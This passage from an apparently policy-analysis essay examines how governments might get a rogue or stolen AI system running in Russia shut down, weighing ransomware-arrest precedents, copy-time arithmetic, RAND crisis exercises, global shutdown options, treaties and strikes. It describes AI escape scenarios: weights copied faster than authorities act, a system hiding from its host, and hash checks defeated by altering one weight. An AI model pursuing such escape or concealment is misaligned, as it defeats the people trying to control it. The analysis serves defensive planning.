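If the system harmed only foreigners, Russia might arrest its operator and leave the machines running. That happened with Aeza, and much of Volosovik's service also survived his arrest. An arrest would achieve even less against a system that could run without its operator. LeakBase is a better precedent, because the Interior Ministry closed the site as well as detaining a suspect.

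Harm to Russians would make a shutdown more likely, but someone would first have to trace the harm to the right machines. If a model built by an American company started stealing from Russian banks, Moscow could mistake the thefts for an American attack, which would give it a reason to retaliate as well as to switch off the machines.

A state that wanted to keep the system would be the hardest to persuade. Recorded Future thinks that in at least some cases Russia already knew about the suspects and arrested them only because Western pressure outweighed their value. If so, enough pressure might also work for AI, but it would take much more to make a state give up an advanced model than a money launderer. Pressure could even backfire, because the system would look more valuable the harder other governments tried to stop it.

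A warning could help a government that didn't know about the system, but it would also tell that government's security services where to find a stolen model. Patel, the former FBI official, believed that the FSB had used American tips to recruit hackers, and it could similarly use a tip about the system to acquire the weights. A foreign government considering a warning would have to decide whether leaving the system with its current operator was worse than risking that the FSB would get it.

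### Delays

Russia's fastest known response to foreign pressure was slow compared with the time it takes to copy a model:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Copying a trillion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit connection | 2.2 hours |
| First infection to locked files in the Akira case | About 44 hours |
| US sanctions on Cryptex to Russia's announcement of arrests | About 6 days |
| Kaseya attack to the REvil raids | 196 days |
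| EU sanctions on Stark to the Dutch arrests | 363 days |

At 2.2 hours each, an operator could make about 65 copies of the model one after another in six days, and more than 2,100 in 196 days. Most of those copies would stay in storage because Russia doesn't have enough spare chips to run them, but switching off the original machines would no longer remove the system.

The two Russian intervals measure slightly different things. The 196 days start with the attack and include the time American investigators needed to gather evidence. The six days probably leave out months of earlier surveillance, so a case that Russia knew nothing about beforehand would likely take longer than that.

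The Dutch interval is the longest in the table, even though the Netherlands cooperates with other countries and was enforcing EU law. Criminal investigations are slow everywhere because prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court. A government that treated an AI system as an emergency could cut the power first and investigate later. In Russia, persuading someone senior that there was an emergency would probably take the most time.

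Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing data. If copying took 93 days, a response within six days would come in time, but one after 196 days would be too late. This protection ends once the weights have left the developer's machines, because an operator in Russia would choose his own connection speed.

### Where ransomware is a poor guide

The state has leverage over ransomware gangs because their members fear prison. An AI system acting alone might not have that fear, but it might still want to avoid provoking a government that controlled its electricity, so it could be more careful than a gang and harder to detect.

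The harm could also grow differently. A ransomware attack damages one organisation, and the state can tolerate many such attacks without much risk to itself. If an AI system was gaining money, copies or access to infrastructure, a government that was indifferent in the first week might not be a month later.

The record also almost entirely concerns arresting people, while an AI emergency would mostly require stopping machines. Russia might act faster than it has in past cases, because disconnecting a building is simpler than preparing a trial. But it might also be more reluctant to act, since no hacker arrested so far was as valuable as an advanced model would be.

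Finally, Russia may be the wrong country to study, because China has far more computing capacity and is a more likely host for a large system. It has its own leading AI developers, which might make its officials quicker to understand the danger but also more suspicious of an American request.

### What Russia has said about AI

Putin has acknowledged the risk. At the Valdai discussion club on 1 October 2026, he said that AI had already made decisions based on its own understanding of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that he also warned of "digital totalitarianism" and asked how states could protect their sovereignty without falling behind technologically. He also called for the world to agree in good time on rules for using AI, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

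Putin has been less solemn elsewhere. In August, he asked students in Novosibirsk about threats from AI. One told Putin he had nothing to fear, and Putin replied with a smile that he had never been afraid of anything. The state broadcaster RT, which reported the exchange, also reported that the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin had offered to share Russia's experience through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

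On 19 November Putin met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, in the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries. RT reported that he said afterwards that all three had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI so that no security threats arose. Their written declaration, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, which the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing.

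Xi went further, calling for the three countries to set up "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*, but he didn't say they should cover AI. AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that experts expected little from the meeting and notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States had expired in February.

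Russia's conduct suggests it prefers rules that leave governments free to decide for themselves. In December 2023 it was one of only four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report. A promise to switch off a system at another country's request would demand much more of Russia than that resolution did. Still, foreign diplomats can quote Putin's own statements, and he could present a shutdown as protecting Russia's sovereignty from a foreign machine.

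### RAND's crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested how US officials might respond to an AI emergency. The participants, 50 in total and 17 of them current or former government staff, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

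Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was an AI system acting alone, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. They could hardly threaten China and ask for its help at the same time. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

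In all four exercises, participants said cooperation with China would be vital once they knew the cause, and a back channel set up in advance would help. They doubted they could arrange international cooperation quickly enough from scratch. Nobody played the Chinese or Russian government, so the exercises show what American officials might ask for but not how another government would respond.

### Global shutdowns, licensed chips and sabotage

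Another RAND study asks what the United States could do alone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the US government. He examines three options and finds none of them reliable:

| Option | How it would work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the ground damage electronics | Buildings shield computers; covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions; other nuclear states might retaliate |
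| Internet shutdown | Major networks withdraw their routes, or the servers at the top of the domain-name system go offline | Many of the networks are outside the United States; an AI system could use numerical addresses; the machines would keep running |
| AI against AI | Self-spreading programs use up the computing power the system needs, or find and delete it | The tools do not exist yet and could themselves escape control |

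Vermeer thinks the third option is more promising than the others but highly speculative. Even if it worked, releasing such a program onto Russian computers would be a cyberattack on Russia.

These findings don't rule out stopping a system confined to one country. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better when the targets are known. The host government is in the best position to take these measures, which is why he strongly emphasises planning with other countries before a crisis.

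Other researchers have proposed ways to reduce the need for the host's consent. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, discusses chips that would need a licence to keep working. If the issuer refused to renew the licence, the chips would stop without anyone entering the building. But this would not affect chips already in Russia, and a buyer could buy Chinese ones instead.

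In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a rival's dangerous bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat is meant for a government choosing whether to build a dangerous system. It would be less useful against a host that never chose to have one, and it can't deter a system that has already escaped.

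### An agreement and a channel before the crisis

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close precedent for agreeing in advance how to handle a dangerous AI system. Each country promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" it. A similar agreement on AI could require the host country to disconnect a system first and cut its power if that failed.

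The duty would be harder to assign for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon's owner normally both understands and controls it, but a stolen model would be understood by its developer while the host had the machines. The agreement would have to say who must share information and what happens to the weights afterwards. A host might agree more readily to a sealed copy under joint guard than to deletion.

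A standing channel would save time. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their round-the-clock Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange warnings about serious cyber incidents. The separate channel that helped bring about the REvil raids ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI channel would need to be protected from being shut down in the same way, perhaps by limiting it to emergencies so that neither side could treat it as a reward for good behaviour.

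The Crocus warning reached Russia, but a recipient may not believe a warning it receives. A channel would therefore be more useful if technical staff on both sides had already worked together and knew what a real alert should look like.

### Evidence the host can check

A useful warning would let Russian engineers confirm the danger themselves. It could give a server's address, the times of particular attacks and the destinations of the server's traffic, which the engineers could compare with their own network records. The developer could also supply the stolen model's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A file on the server with the same hash would almost certainly be the stolen model.

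A matching hash would show only that the model was there, and Russian officials would still have to accept that it was dangerous. Changing a single number in the weights would also defeat the check by producing a different hash. Recordings of the system's behaviour would be better evidence of danger but easier to dismiss as fabricated. The most convincing evidence might be attacks on Russian computers that Russia's own specialists had investigated.

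A more detailed warning is easier to believe but also more useful to a government that wants to keep the system. The sender could begin with enough information to isolate the machine and hold back anything that would help someone run the model. The FSB could still copy the weights, but it would have less help in using them.

### Inducements

The nuclear programmes suggest that paying a host state can work when it shares some of the fear. Other governments could offer to compensate the data centre's owner for lost business and equipment. The Russian government would probably prefer advanced chips or sanctions relief, and its prisoner exchanges show that it is willing to bargain for people it wants back.

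Bargaining takes time, however. Vinnik and Kasatkin each spent months or years in custody before they were exchanged. Payment would also reward a government for having a dangerous system on its territory, which could make the next government less careful. Agreeing on compensation in advance would reduce both problems, particularly if the host were paid only after shutting the system down within a fixed time.

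### Acting without the host's consent

The safest measures are those foreign governments can take at home while they negotiate, but these would only limit what a system in Russia could do abroad.

Breaking into the Russian machines would go further. A covert operation might disable the system and leave the building intact, and the FBI got into REvil's servers without Russia's help. But an AI system might notice intruders faster than REvil did. Russian officials who discovered the operation might not believe it targeted only the AI system, especially if the data centre also served banks or the armed forces.

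A physical attack would be far more dangerous. Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian data centres, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so the attacks did not start a new conflict. An American strike would be the first open attack by one of the two largest nuclear powers on the other's territory. Even if the United States invoked the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to justify the strike, that would not determine how Russia responded. Vermeer warns that using an electromagnetic pulse without communicating first would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike".

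A conventional strike on one building would be less alarming than that. Advance notice might make its purpose clearer, but it would also give the operator time to move the weights. A trillion-parameter model fits on a single portable drive, so the attackers could destroy the data centre, risk a war and still not know whether they had removed the system.
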